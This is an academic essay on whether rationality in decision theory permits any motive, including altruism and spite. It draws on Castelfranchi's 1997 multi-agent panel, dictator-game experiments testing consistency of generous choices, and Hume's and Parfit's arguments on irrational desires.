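# Subjective rationality and the claim that a rational agent can have any motive

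## The claim that rationality allows any motive

In decision theory, economics and much of artificial intelligence, a rational agent chooses well by its own preferences and beliefs. This is subjective rationality, and it allows preferences for anything. A miser who wants only money can be rational in this sense, and so can a nurse who wants only her patients to recover, provided each of them picks suitable means. Many people nevertheless take "rational" to mean "selfish", largely because the textbook agent in economics has economic rationality, which means that it both chooses well and wants only its own material gain.

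In 1997 Cristiano Castelfranchi, of the Italian National Research Council, argued that a rational agent need not be selfish. A designer can give an artificial agent benevolence (some positive weight on what others receive), concern for how a group fares, or altruism (wanting another's good for its own sake) without making it less rational. He added that the agent might be less efficient, less adaptive or less competitive.

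### The 1997 panel

In December 1997, Castelfranchi spoke on a panel about rationality at a University of Warwick workshop on multi-agent systems, which are collections of programs that each pursue goals and have to deal with one another. *Foundations of Multi-Agent Systems* (Luck, d'Inverno and Fisher, 1998) describes the workshop's panel debates as "sometimes heated". The panel published its answers the following year in *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998), which begins with the problem of agents that have limited time, memory and information. Before answering, Castelfranchi wanted to clear up a confusion about the word "rational".

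He started by arguing that decision theory, read correctly, is "an empty shell", a method for picking the best move, or a good enough one, once somebody has supplied a set of motives and their order of importance. A motive here is something the agent wants for its own sake. The method works the same way whether the motives concern money, art, affection or reputation.

Castelfranchi also denied that utility is a motive. Economists describe a rational agent as one that maximises its utility, which makes utility sound like something the agent wants. In his view, it is an abstraction that belongs to the mechanism for choosing among the agent's actual motives. This matters for the familiar argument that everyone is selfish because everyone maximises their own utility. If utility only records how an agent ranks outcomes, an agent can maximise it without seeking anything for itself.

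Castelfranchi predicted that economists and game theorists would call all this obvious and still confuse rationality with particular motives. He thought that anyone who used their framework to build software would accidentally adopt a narrow theory of motivation, in which agents are selfish and pursue profit. Even if he was wrong about this, his conclusion would stand, because it rests on what he said about decision theory and utility.

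However, the conclusion conflates postulating a motive in a model with building it into a machine. Castelfranchi wrote that we can "postulate" any motive we want or need in our agents. This is plainly true of a model on paper, where writing down a benevolent preference is enough to give the agent one. Building a working machine that is benevolent is a different task, and the fact that decision theory doesn't restrict preferences does not make it easier.

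The panel's own report contains the confusion Castelfranchi was warning about. Its introduction says, "very crudely", that an agent is rational if it "tends to act in its own best interest". The next paragraph gives the economists' version, in which a utility function assigns a value to every possible outcome and the rational agent maximises it. An agent whose utility function puts a stranger's recovery at the top can pass this second test while neglecting its own interest, as most people would understand those words. A later question to the panel relies on that ordinary meaning, not on a broader one that covers whatever the agent cares about. It asked the panellists to choose between Margaret Thatcher, as a spokeswoman for self-interest, and the playwright J. B. Priestley, who thought people should act in the interests of their society. Anyone who sided with Priestley was to explain how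 to reconcile this with individual rational action. On Castelfranchi's view there is nothing to reconcile, because an agent that wants its society to do well, and acts accordingly, is already individually rational.

His charge against economists is fairer to their habits than to their stated doctrine. Boitani (2026), in *Homo Economicus, Selfishness, Ethics and Economics*, traces the link between rationality and selfishness through the nineteenth century. John Stuart Mill limited political economy to the study of man as a being who desires wealth, and Francis Edgeworth took it as a first principle that each agent follows only his own interest. Both knew that they were simplifying. Robbins (1932), the British economist who defined economics as the study of scarce means with alternative uses, dropped the simplification. He took people's valuations as given, and allowed that people might be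 pure egoists, pure altruists, pure ascetics or, more probably, mixtures. One of his examples is a customer who pays a little extra for bread because he cares about his baker's happiness, and price theory applies to this customer as easily as to a bargain hunter.

Castelfranchi's claim that rationality allows any motive had thus already been in print for some sixty years, yet people still confuse rationality with self-interest. In *Rational != Self-interested* (2014), the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes the economist Chris House, who wrote that self-interest guides all economic decisions and, a few lines later, that being rational means choosing on the basis of one's own preferences. Gelman objects that self-interest concerns ends and rationality concerns means, so each can occur without the other. Someone who puts savings into index funds is rational and self-interested, while someone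 who gives thousands of dollars to a charity that careful evaluators recommend is rational and unselfish. Day trading on tips from dubious websites is self-interested and irrational, and running into a burning house to save a goldfish with two days to live is neither self-interested nor rational. Gelman also answers the objection that the donor must be selfish too, since she did what she wanted. If doing what one wants were enough for selfishness, all behaviour would be selfish, and we would need a new word for people who care only about themselves.

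### What the formal theory requires

An agent's preferences over a set of outcomes are complete if, for any outcomes x and y, it finds x at least as good as y, or y at least as good as x, or both, in which case it is indifferent between them. Its preferences are transitive if, whenever it finds x at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, it also finds x at least as good as z. An agent that meets both conditions has a ranking of the outcomes. When it knows what each choice will bring, it chooses rationally if it prefers no other available outcome to the one it picks.

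Utility is defined from the ranking, as a way of writing it down in numbers. For a finite set of outcomes, let u(x) be the number of outcomes that x is at least as good as, counting x itself. If the agent finds x at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as every outcome that y is at least as good as, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If the agent strictly prefers x, then x is included in its own count but not in the count for y, so u(x) > u(y). These numbers reproduce the ranking, and any other numbers in the same order would represent it equally well. Infinite sets of outcomes and choices between gambles need further conditions, but those also concern the structure of the ranking, not what the agent cares about.

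Suppose that Ann can bring about one of three outcomes for herself and Ben:

| Outcome | Ann receives | Ben receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 6 |

Ann prefers B to C, C to A, and B to A, so her ranking is B, C, A, and the construction above gives these outcomes utilities of 3, 2 and 1. She will give up five units of her own to get C instead of A. A selfish Ann would rank the outcomes A, B, C, with utilities of 3, 2 and 1 in that order. Both rankings satisfy completeness and transitivity. With a strict preference in each of the three pairs, there are eight possible patterns of answers, of which six are rankings. The other two are cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A, and the reverse), and these are the only patterns that the conditions exclude. Deleting the two columns of payoffs would not change which patterns are excluded, because completeness and transitivity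 depend only on the preferences among the letters.

Software agents also illustrate this. In his lecture at the workshop, Ken Binmore, a game theorist at University College London, described programs that try to satisfy only their users' goals. Such a program ranks outcomes by how good or bad they are for its user, and game theorists apply the same mathematics to it as to a trader haggling for himself.

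Boitani, following Fabio Ranchetti's work on the history of utility, argues that economists failed to strip the idea of its old meaning, since they keep returning to some calculation of pleasures and pains. That may well be true of much of economists' use of utility, especially when they try to judge how well off people are. But Castelfranchi needs only the construction above, which makes no use of pleasure.

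Robbins used "consistent" to mean transitive, and he explained transitivity as the absence of any further gain from "internal arbitrage", that is, from rearranging one's own choices. He allowed that a sensible person may leave some inconsistencies alone when resolving them would take more attention than it is worth. The economist Maurice Allais made consistency the only test of an agent's ends, which he regarded as otherwise arbitrary. The philosopher Adrian Piper agrees with Allais, but points out in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* that philosophers ordinarily call two sentences consistent when neither contradicts the other, and that ends in an ordered set do not stand in that relation. A transitive ranking therefore shows only that an agent's choices are orderly. It cannot settle whether David Hume was right to deny that a motive can be irrational in itself.

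Completeness is hard for any real agent to satisfy, since the agent must be able to compare every outcome with every other. Castelfranchi doubted that agents with genuine motives work like this. He thought they start from their currently active goals and look for means to achieve them, instead of searching all possible goals for the one with the highest return, and that they don't treat one goal as a substitute for another. His claim is therefore conditional, that *even if* we adopt the framework of decision theory, we may put in any motive. Given the conditions above, it should also be amended slightly to require that the motive yield a ranking.

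### Two senses of "subjective"

Castelfranchi justifies the claim by saying that the definition of rationality is subjective, which can mean relative to the agent's ends or relative to its beliefs. Herbert Simon, who made limited reasoning a subject of study in economics, wrote about both. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, he defines "substantive" rationality so that whether an actor is rational depends on his situation and his goals, but on nothing else about him. In *Rationality in Psychology and Economics* (1986), Simon insists on separating the real world from the actor's perception of it and reasoning about it.

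Suppose a woman gives her sick neighbour a medicine that she has good reason to trust but that happens to be useless. Given her aim, she chose well by her beliefs but badly by the facts. Both verdicts would be the same if she took the medicine for her own illness, so whether we judge her by her beliefs or by the facts doesn't affect whether her motive was selfish. The claim that a rational agent can be benevolent needs only the sense of rationality that is relative to ends. Castelfranchi drew a similar separation when he called his distinction "orthogonal" to the one between perfect and bounded rationality. An agent can be selfish or benevolent regardless of how much she knows or how well she calculates.

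### Efficient, adaptive, competitive

The concession in the second half of Castelfranchi's claim is harder to assess, because Binmore and colleagues name the criteria without defining them. However they are defined, the criteria cannot score an agent by its own utility. An altruist who gives away her dinner gets an outcome she ranks higher, so altruism would never lower anyone's score. The criteria need a measure that stays the same when motives change, such as material payoff, which is what the agent itself receives in money, offspring or profit.

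Efficiency in everyday speech means reaching a goal with the fewest resources. Piper calls this the "pedestrian" sense and distinguishes it from the economists' sense, which goes back to Vilfredo Pareto. The pedestrian sense is of little use here, because a benevolent agent can use as few resources in pursuing its goal as a selfish one. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other available outcome gives someone more and no one less. On this definition, efficiency is a property of outcomes, and a motive is inefficient when agents who have it reach an outcome that is not Pareto efficient.

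A trait is adaptive if it tends to persist or spread in a population because of the material payoffs it brings its bearers. James Doran, another panellist, preferred to relate social phenomena to the long-term survival of the whole society. The two tests can give different results, since a habit of sacrifice may help a society last even as the habit dies out because the people who have it leave fewer and fewer descendants.

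Competitiveness means doing better than particular rivals, in profit or in share of wealth, and so outlasting them. A firm that doubles its profit therefore becomes less competitive if a rival's profit triples.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In a standard example from game theory, the rational choice depends on what the players want. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the material payoffs, with the row player's first.

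| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who wants only its own payoff should defect, because defecting brings 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two such players get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only outcome in the table that is not Pareto efficient. It is also the only equilibrium between these players, meaning the only pair of choices in which neither player could get an outcome it prefers by changing its own choice alone.

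Now take a player who wants the largest total. If the other player cooperates, the total is 6 when this player cooperates and 5 when it defects. If the other defects, the totals are 5 and 2. Cooperation is better in both cases, just as defection was for the selfish player. This player doesn't need to trust its partner or expect repayment. It would cooperate even if it knew that its partner would defect and that it would receive nothing itself, because the total would still be larger. Anyone who calls the selfish player rational for defecting has to call this one rational for cooperating.

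Strictly speaking, two players who want the largest total payoff are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because they choose by the total. But the material payoffs are unchanged, and the criteria apply to those. Two such players get 3 each, which is efficient, while two selfish players get 1 each. In a mixed pair, the benevolent player gets 0 and the selfish player gets 5, so benevolence makes its bearer less competitive. The outcome is still Pareto efficient, because any change that gave the benevolent player more would give the selfish player less. Weaker degrees of benevolence than caring about the total can lead to other results.

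Castelfranchi described two ways of getting agents to serve a group. A society can leave the motives alone and change the payoffs, with prizes, punishments or taxes such as those on pollution. In this game, a fine of more than 2 for defecting would make a selfish player cooperate, because defecting would then earn it less than 3 against a cooperator and less than 0 against a defector. Alternatively, a society or a designer can leave the payoffs alone and supply a motive such as sympathy, group identity or altruism, through upbringing, inheritance or design. Castelfranchi called this second kind of agent "ready to sacrifice", and it is subjectively rational without being economically rational. He observed that human societies use both methods, and he wanted experiments on which works better where. The methods may interfere with each other. Boitani, drawing on the economist Samuel Bowles, argues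 that incentives designed for selfish people can crowd out the concern for others that people already had.

Binmore rejected Priestley's position, arguing that a workable society "cannot rely on people being saints". It has to accept that people respond to incentives, he wrote, so only equilibria can last as social contracts. This argument does not show that saints, meaning people with pro-social motives, are irrational or that equilibria exclude them. Two players who want the largest total are in equilibrium when they both cooperate. Binmore also needs the premise that saints are too rare to count on or that they would not survive.

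His lecture suggested such a premise for software. According to Luck and colleagues, he held that new exploitative agents can invade a system and disrupt it unless the predicted outcome is an equilibrium. The programs he had in mind work for different users, and a designer can fix the motives of her own agents but not anyone else's. Suppose every agent in a system wants the largest total, and a newcomer arrives that wants only its own payoff. The newcomer will collect 5 from each of them, while they collect 3 from one another and nothing from the newcomer.

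## Unselfish choices that pass a test of rationality

Ann and the player who wants the largest total have preferences that form a ranking because both are invented characters. Real people who give money to strangers may have no ranking behind their choices. They may misunderstand the game, or give on one occasion and keep the money on the next for no consistent reason. In that case, decision theory would still permit unselfish motives, but the unselfish behaviour we actually see would be a poor example of rational choice.

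In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested whether some ranking of the possible outcomes could explain how students gave money away. GARP is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a consistency test that economists also apply to people's shopping.

### A dictator game with prices

In a dictator game, one person receives a sum of money and decides how much of it, if any, to pass to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Many people pass something, which a selfish dictator wouldn't do. A single decision can't be inconsistent, since giving $3 out of $10 fits many possible rankings of the options. To detect inconsistency, an experimenter needs several decisions whose options overlap.

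Andreoni and Miller therefore had each student divide tokens between herself and a stranger, with each token worth a different amount to the two people. One question offered 60 tokens, each worth one point if the student kept it and two if she passed it on, and each point was worth ten cents. When a token is worth three points kept and one point passed, each point for the stranger costs the student three points. When the values are reversed, it costs her a third of a point. Giving thus has a price, and economists can study the demand for it as they would for any other good. On average, the students responded to the price. Out of 40 tokens, they passed 8 when a point for the stranger cost three points and 12.8 when it cost a third of a point.

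The 176 subjects came from intermediate and upper-level economics courses. Students in four sessions faced eight budgets each, and the 34 students in a fifth session faced eleven. Afterwards the experimenters picked one of each student's decisions at random and carried it out, with another student as the recipient, so any decision could cost the student real money.

### How GARP catches a contradiction

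If someone chooses A when B was also available, her choice reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. These comparisons can be chained, so choosing A over B and B over C ranks A at least as high as C. Under GARP, if her choices rank A at least as high as B, directly or through a chain, she must never choose B when she could have divided the same tokens to give both people more than A does.

Two of Andreoni and Miller's budgets are enough to show how the test works. Each has 40 tokens, which the chooser can keep or pass to another person. On the first budget, the chooser gives up 3 points for each token passed, and the other person receives 1. On the second, the chooser gives up 1 point and the other person receives 3. The table shows the points both people would end up with for five kinds of chooser, with the chooser's own points first.

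| Chooser | Giving is dear | Giving is cheap | GARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives everything | 0, 40 | 0, 120 | passes |
| Always keeps everything | 120, 0 | 40, 0 | passes |
| Always equalises | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | passes |
| Maximises the total | 120, 0 | 0, 120 | passes |
| Gives everything when it is dear, keeps everything when it is cheap | 0, 40 | 40, 0 | fails |

The person who always gives everything leaves the stranger with 40 points on the expensive budget and 120 on the cheap one. On the cheap budget, she could have left herself 0 points and the stranger 40 with tokens to spare, so by choosing 0 and 120 she ranks it above 0 and 40. Her choice on the expensive budget doesn't contradict this ranking, because she couldn't give the stranger 120 points there. She passes the test, although she keeps nothing for herself on either budget.

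The person in the last row contradicts herself. On the dear budget she chose 0 for herself and 40 for the stranger. She could have passed 20 tokens to get 60 for herself and 20 for the stranger, which is more for both than 40 and 0, so she apparently prefers 0 and 40 to 40 and 0. On the cheap budget she chose 40 for herself and 0 for the stranger. Passing 20 tokens there would have given her 20 and the stranger 60, which is more for both than 0 and 40, so she apparently prefers 40 and 0 to 0 and 40. She fails the test and the person who maximises the total passes, although both gave away 40 tokens over the two decisions, so the amount a person gives does not determine the result.

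GARP requires slightly more than completeness and transitivity. The students had to hand out all their tokens, so nobody could pick 40 and 0 on the dear budget. The argument uses that option only because it is worse than 60 and 20, which assumes that more for both people is better. Someone who wanted one of the two people to end up with exactly 40 points and the other with none would make both choices in the last row and still have a complete and transitive ranking. GARP tests whether the choices could have come from a *well-behaved* utility function, meaning one that is continuous, monotonic (more for either person is better) and convex (roughly, a mixture of two equally good outcomes is at least as good as either). The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices from straight-line budgets like these pass the test exactly when such a function could have produced them.

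### What the students chose

Eighteen of the 176 students violated the axiom at least once, most of them only slightly. Andreoni and Miller measured severity with an index, also due to Afriat, of how far the budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. A score of 1 means the budgets would barely have to shrink, while the person in the last row of the table would score one third. Fourteen of the eighteen scored 1, and only three scored below 0.95, the conventional threshold for a serious violation.

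These figures are informative because the test is easy to fail. Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 choosers who picked a division at random on every budget, and 78 per cent of them failed on the eight budgets and 95 per cent on the eleven. The corresponding failure rates among the students were 9 and 15 per cent. A second simulation drew each answer from those that real students had given to the same question, and 76 and 86 per cent of these composite choosers failed. This comparison is more informative because the composites were just as generous as the students but combined answers from different people.

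Andreoni and Miller cite an experiment by Reinhard Sippel in which 95 per cent of subjects violated GARP when choosing for themselves among eight goods, from Coca-Cola to video games. The comparison is rough, because eight goods offer more ways to violate GARP than two, but it still makes it hard to argue that people's rationality fails specifically when they are generous.

The students' preferences varied widely. Forty of them, or 22.7 per cent, kept everything every time. Another 14.2 per cent always equalised the payoffs, and 6.2 per cent gave each token to whoever would get more points for it, which maximises the total. The rest fitted none of these patterns exactly. When Andreoni and Miller sorted everyone by the nearest pattern, 47 per cent counted as selfish, so their remark that only a quarter of subjects are selfish is true only of the students who kept everything every time.

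The total-maximisers are real counterparts of the player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma whatever the other does. Andreoni and Miller used their estimates to predict the rate of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with randomly assigned partners, that they had run years earlier. They predicted between 6 and 22 per cent, depending on what students who were only close to this type would do. The actual rate had been 20 per cent, so the upper end of the range is about right, though the range is wide.

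Budgets like these cannot distinguish selfishness from spite, because a person who wants the stranger to have less will keep every token, just like a person who doesn't care about the stranger. So in the fifth session Andreoni and Miller added five decisions in which they fixed the division of tokens and let the student choose only what a token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. With 10 tokens for the student and 130 for the stranger, a value of 10 cents gave the student $1 and the stranger $13. A student who chose six cents instead would get 60 cents and leave the stranger with $7.80, giving up 40 cents to reduce the stranger's payment by $5.20.

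Eight of the 34 students lowered the value at least once, mostly when the stranger stood to get more than they did. Andreoni and Miller read this as jealousy or spite. Such preferences are not monotonic, but they can still form a ranking. Four of the eight students made choices consistent with some convex preference, and the other four did not. If a rational agent can have any motive, then ill will towards strangers can be as rational as kindness, and some of these students seem to have been both rational and spiteful.

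### Longer tests and a replication

Eight or eleven decisions give people few chances to contradict themselves. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, collected fifty decisions from each of 76 Berkeley undergraduates. A computer drew budgets at random and displayed them as graphs, and the students clicked on the division they wanted. They could also click below the budget line and throw money away, so the inferior options that GARP relies on were available.

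Only 8 of the 76 students had no violations, and all eight always kept everything, so on a strict reading nobody who gave anything away was fully consistent. This matters less given that all 25,000 simulated random choosers also failed, and much more badly, with an average score of 0.60 on Afriat's index. Among the students, 54 scored above 0.90, compared with only 12 of the random choosers. Some of those 54 were selfish, and consistency is easy for selfish people. But even if all 20 perfectly selfish students were among the 54, that leaves 34 of the other 56 above 0.90. Most of the unselfish students were therefore far more consistent than random choosers.

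Fisman and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with the earlier result. Random choosers averaged 0.91 on only eight randomly drawn budgets, so a high score on a short test means little. The better evidence in Andreoni and Miller's experiment is the share of students with no violations, compared with the same share among random choosers.

Each student made fifty decisions, enough to estimate individual preferences. Of the 45 students whose choices were consistent enough and not simply selfish, 22 kept a larger share when giving became more expensive, which tends to raise the total. Another 14 kept a smaller share, which tends to narrow the gap between the two people. Most of the others were on the borderline between these groups. In the published version, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) added budgets for three people, to separate how people weigh their own payoff against other people's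 from how they weigh one stranger's payoff against another's.

In *Altruistic Preferences in the Dictator Game*, Xue and Ohtsubo (2020) repeated Andreoni and Miller's experiment with Japanese undergraduates, once for small sums (78 students) and once for sums close to the original ones (58 students). The choices of 85 per cent of the first group and 81 per cent of the second contained no violations. Classified by nearest type, 73 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second were equalisers, compared with 30 per cent of the American sample. One participant passed every token in every game, and so fits the first row of the table.

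In a warning that applies to all of these experiments, Xue and Ohtsubo point out that a student who follows a rule of thumb such as "split it evenly" will produce the same orderly answers as a student who wants the stranger to do as well as she does. Passing GARP shows that a ranking could have produced someone's choices, which is enough to answer the suggestion that generous people are choosing at random. It doesn't show that the person wanted the stranger's good for its own sake, which altruism requires. It also doesn't show that the person's preferences were complete, because the students had to answer every question whether or not they could compare the options.

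### When the dictator may also take

In the standard dictator game, the dictator can only give, so the most selfish choice is to give nothing. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, assigned students at the University of Maryland to four versions of the game, three of which also allowed taking. Both players had $5, and the dictator had another $5. In the first version, dictators could give up to $5. In the second they could also take $1 from the other player, and in the third they could take up to $5. The fourth was the same as the third, except that both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

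| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| May take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| May take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| May take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar drop when he let dictators give up to seven units or take up to two. If people cared only about how much each player ended up with, it is odd that so many would give a dollar in one game but nothing in another, when giving a dollar had the same result in both. List thinks that people infer what is expected of them from the options available. When dictators can only give or keep, they have to give to avoid looking selfish, whereas someone who could have taken $5 and takes nothing has already shown some restraint. He doesn't conclude that people are selfish after all, since many dictators in every version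 passed up the most selfish option. When the money was earned, about two thirds neither gave nor took.

The usual models of fairness have trouble explaining this, but whether it conflicts with rationality depends on the details. If a dictator who would give $1 in the first version is choosing by a ranking of payoffs, then once she may also take $1, she can still give $1, or take $1 if she likes that better. She can't switch to giving nothing, because she could have given nothing before and preferred to give. Cox, List and colleagues (2024) point out in *Moral Costs and Rational Choice* that convexity also rules out the jump from giving to taking, since a person who makes it likes both ends of the range better than the middle. If preferences were convex, the share who gave nothing in the first version, 29 per cent, should match the share who gave nothing or took a dollar in the second, which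 was 65 per cent. The result therefore refutes convex preferences over payoffs, including the best-known models of fairness, but the choices could still fit a ranking that isn't convex.

A later experiment by Oleg Korenok, Edward Millner and Laura Razzolini is harder to accommodate. As Cox and colleagues describe it, the dictator always chose from the same divisions of $20, and only the initial ownership of the money varied. Recipients ended up with $4.05 on average when the dictator began with all of it, and $6.31 when the recipient did. Anyone who ranks divisions of $20 will choose the same division both times, whatever the ranking. Cox and colleagues conclude that a complete and transitive ranking of the two payoffs cannot explain the data. Their own experiment also went against the theory. According to the 2016 version of *Moral Costs and Rational Choice*, the choices of more than 325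 dictators violated the contraction axiom, under which removing options a person didn't choose should not change what she does choose.

None of this contradicts what Andreoni and Miller observed, because they kept the setting fixed and varied only the prices. They expected preferences to shift with the rules and framing of a game, and they wrote that many things besides the final allocation of money probably matter to people. But the natural reading of their result, that each student has a fixed concern for strangers' payoffs, does need revising. The students chose consistently in a game where they could affect the stranger only by giving, and some of them might have taken money if the form had let them.

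### Whether consistency is an empty standard

The obvious fix is to let people rank more than payoffs. Taking $5 from someone and declining to give her $5 are different acts, and caring about the difference is hardly irrational. Critics reply that if we may redescribe outcomes whenever choices look inconsistent, any conduct will count as consistent.

They are right about unlimited redescription. One person gave everything when giving was expensive and kept everything when it was cheap. We could say she chose "0 for me and 40 for the stranger, when giving was expensive" on the first budget and "40 for me and 0 for the stranger, when giving was cheap" on the second. Every option on the first budget is then a different outcome from every option on the second. She never had the chance to choose between the two outcomes she picked, even indirectly, so her choices can't conflict. The same kind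 of redescription would let all 50,000 random choosers pass the test.

Researchers can solve this problem by settling the description before they look at the choices. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2011), in *Impure Altruism in Dictators' Giving*, did this for the idea that people value the act of giving as well as its result. Someone who values both should choose differently from someone who cares only about the result when the recipient already has some money. Suppose a dictator with $10 passes $5 because she wants the payoffs to be equal. If she instead starts with $9 and the recipient with $1, she will pass $4 if she cares only about payoffs, and more than $4 if she also likes giving.

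Korenok and colleagues gave each of 119 dictators 18 budgets with varying prices and starting amounts. Preferences over the two payoffs could explain the choices of 40 per cent of them, and adding the amount passed as a third concern raised this to 66 per cent. The test behind the higher figure was somewhat lenient, because three goods that all depend on one decision have no real prices, and the experimenters had to supply artificial prices that made the choices fit. Even so, the choices of 41 dictators remained inconsistent, which could not have happened if every set of choices counted as consistent.

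A taste for giving differs from wanting the recipient to do well. Its effects are unselfish, but a person can have it without caring much about the recipient, so these choices may not all be altruistic.

Cox and colleagues propose a theory in which a person's choice depends on a "moral reference point", which they calculate from what each player starts with and the least that each could end up with. A split of $6 for me and $4 for you looks generous if you could have ended up with nothing, but selfish if the rules guaranteed you $4 anyway. The theory predicts which way choices will move when the reference point moves, so an experiment can prove it wrong. Cox and colleagues are responding to the economist Amartya Sen, who asked for a theory of choice that goes beyond internal consistency to objectives, values or norms. Sen also doubted that everything people do on principle expresses a preference.

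Castelfranchi called decision theory an empty shell, meaning that it doesn't specify an agent's motives. Critics make a different charge, that it doesn't restrict conduct at all. If they were right, his claim that a benevolent agent is no less rational than a selfish one would be true but worthless, because an agent that acted at random would be no less rational either. An agent's designer can avoid this problem by specifying, before the agent makes any choices, which outcomes it is to rank. An experimenter who tests a student or a language model has to guess which outcomes they are ranking, and a failed test may mean only that she guessed wrong.

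## Whether a motive can be irrational in itself

Consistency tests compare a person's choices with one another, so a strange ranking can pass them if it is orderly. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a man who cares greatly about people living less than a mile from his home and little about anyone further away. He gives generously to a relief fund when a flood hits people inside the mile, but doesn't help when it hits people a mile and a quarter away. He draws the line there because he cares much less about suffering beyond it, not to keep his charity affordable. Parfit called this pattern Within-a-Mile-Altruism and thought it irrational.

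Suppose the man gives an injury inside the mile a weight of 1 and the same injury outside a weight of 0.1. He will then prevent two injuries inside the mile rather than fifteen outside, which have a combined weight of only 1.5, but he will switch if there are twenty-one outside. These weights rank every combination of injuries completely and transitively, so the man is subjectively rational. If he is still irrational, rationality must involve more than Castelfranchi allowed, and some motives are incompatible with it.

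### Why a desire cannot be false

More than two centuries earlier, Hume gave the standard argument for not calling such a man irrational, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He wanted to show that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion, his word for desires and emotions generally.

Hume holds that reasoning either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or traces causes and effects. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and the arithmetic wouldn't move him if he didn't care about paying. Similarly, someone may learn that one thing causes another, but he won't act on that knowledge if he is indifferent to both. Hume concludes that reason supplies no impulse of its own, and since only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, reason can't hold one back either.

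Hume then argues that no passion can be contrary to reason, because only something that represents the world can conflict with truth. A belief can be false because the world may differ from how the belief represents it. Hume thinks passions represent nothing, since when he is angry, he no more refers to some other object than when he is thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall.

The comparison with height goes too far, since anger is usually anger at somebody, and a wish for a neighbour's recovery is about the neighbour. But the conclusion still holds without the comparison, because a wish can be about the world without being a description of it. If the neighbour dies, the belief that she would recover was false, but the wish that she recover is only unfulfilled.

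Hume allows that we may loosely call a passion unreasonable in two cases: when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, and when the person chooses means that won't work. Someone who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste good will stop longing for it once he learns that it doesn't. Even in these cases, the fault lies in the judgement. Where there is no false judgement, reason can neither justify nor condemn the passion. In Hume's famous example, it doesn't conflict with reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He says the same about choosing his own "total ruin" to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness, and about preferring what he admits is his own lesser good to his greater.

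The example of the stranger is more useful here because it is an extreme form of altruism, and Hume doesn't look for a hidden benefit to the altruist. But his argument doesn't favour altruists, because he lists benevolence as a calm passion, along with resentment, love of life and kindness to children. Calm passions cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. In his view, someone who believes that reason requires her to help a stranger has made this mistake about a calm desire.

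Some scholars have read these passages as showmanship or looked elsewhere in Hume for limits on what a rational person can want. Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, argues that Hume meant what he wrote, and she counts this against him. Her examples of ends that seem irrational include counting blades of grass, which she takes from the philosopher John Rawls, and spending one's evenings howling at the moon. If reason only finds means, nobody can explain what is wrong with these ends. She also points out that Hume's conclusion doesn't follow just from the idea that reason is a capacity for inference and calculation. It needs the further premise that acting rationally means using this capacity to get what one wants.

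Piper also objects to philosophers who defend a moral theory by arguing that a rational chooser would adopt it whatever her ends were. If the theory serves every end, it serves immoral ones too. If the philosophers instead assume that the chooser is benevolent, they have assumed the morality they set out to defend. Castelfranchi never offered rationality as a justification for benevolence, so the objection doesn't apply to him, but it does limit what others can infer from his claim. The fact that altruism is compatible with rationality is no argument for altruism, because cruelty is compatible with rationality too.

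Hume's argument is more permissive than decision theory. A woman who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A need not believe anything false, so she isn't irrational by Hume's argument. Under decision theory, her preferences are irrational because they don't rank the three options. But this criticism applies only to how a person's desires fit together, so it doesn't apply to the man with the mile, whose desires are consistent.

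### Three versions of the Present-aim Theory

According to what Parfit calls the Present-aim Theory, what a person has most reason to do depends on her desires at the time of acting. He leaves out desires for mere means. For example, a man who wants to join a library only to meet a beautiful librarian has no unfulfilled desire once a friend introduces them. The remaining desires are roughly what this report calls motives, though Parfit also includes intentions and projects. The theory has three versions, which treat the man with the mile differently.

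On the Instrumental version, which is close to Hume's position, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil her present desires. On this view, the man has a strong reason to help flood victims inside the mile and very little reason to help those outside it, and nobody who understands his desires can say he is making a mistake.

On the Deliberative version, the verdict depends on what he *would* want if he knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and was free from distorting influences. Many people who ignore distant suffering might fail this test, because they have never pictured it properly or wrongly believe that their money wouldn't arrive. But the man's indifference need not come from ignorance. If he would still be indifferent after ideal deliberation, the verdict is the same as before.

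A defender of this version could reply that nobody who was thinking clearly would care about a line one mile from home. Parfit asks whether this is a definition or a prediction. If it is a definition, the defender has had to decide which desires are irrational to define clear thinking, and so has conceded that desires can be irrational in themselves. If it is a prediction, it might be wrong. Even if it were right, a complete theory of rationality should imply that such desires are irrational, rather than depend on clear thinkers never having them.

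On the Critical version, which Parfit supports, some desires are irrational in themselves, and others may be rationally required. A person has most reason to do what would best fulfil those of her present desires that are not irrational. Parfit uses "irrational" in a milder sense than most people do, to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree. The more open to criticism a desire is, the weaker the reason it provides.

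Parfit criticises the man's pattern of concern, but it is less clear how the man should correct it. He could care more about people outside the mile or less about people inside it. Parfit concedes that having no concern for others at all, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". So if the man stopped caring about his neighbours, he would be a worse person but might no longer be irrational. The case therefore cannot show that reason favours altruism over selfishness.

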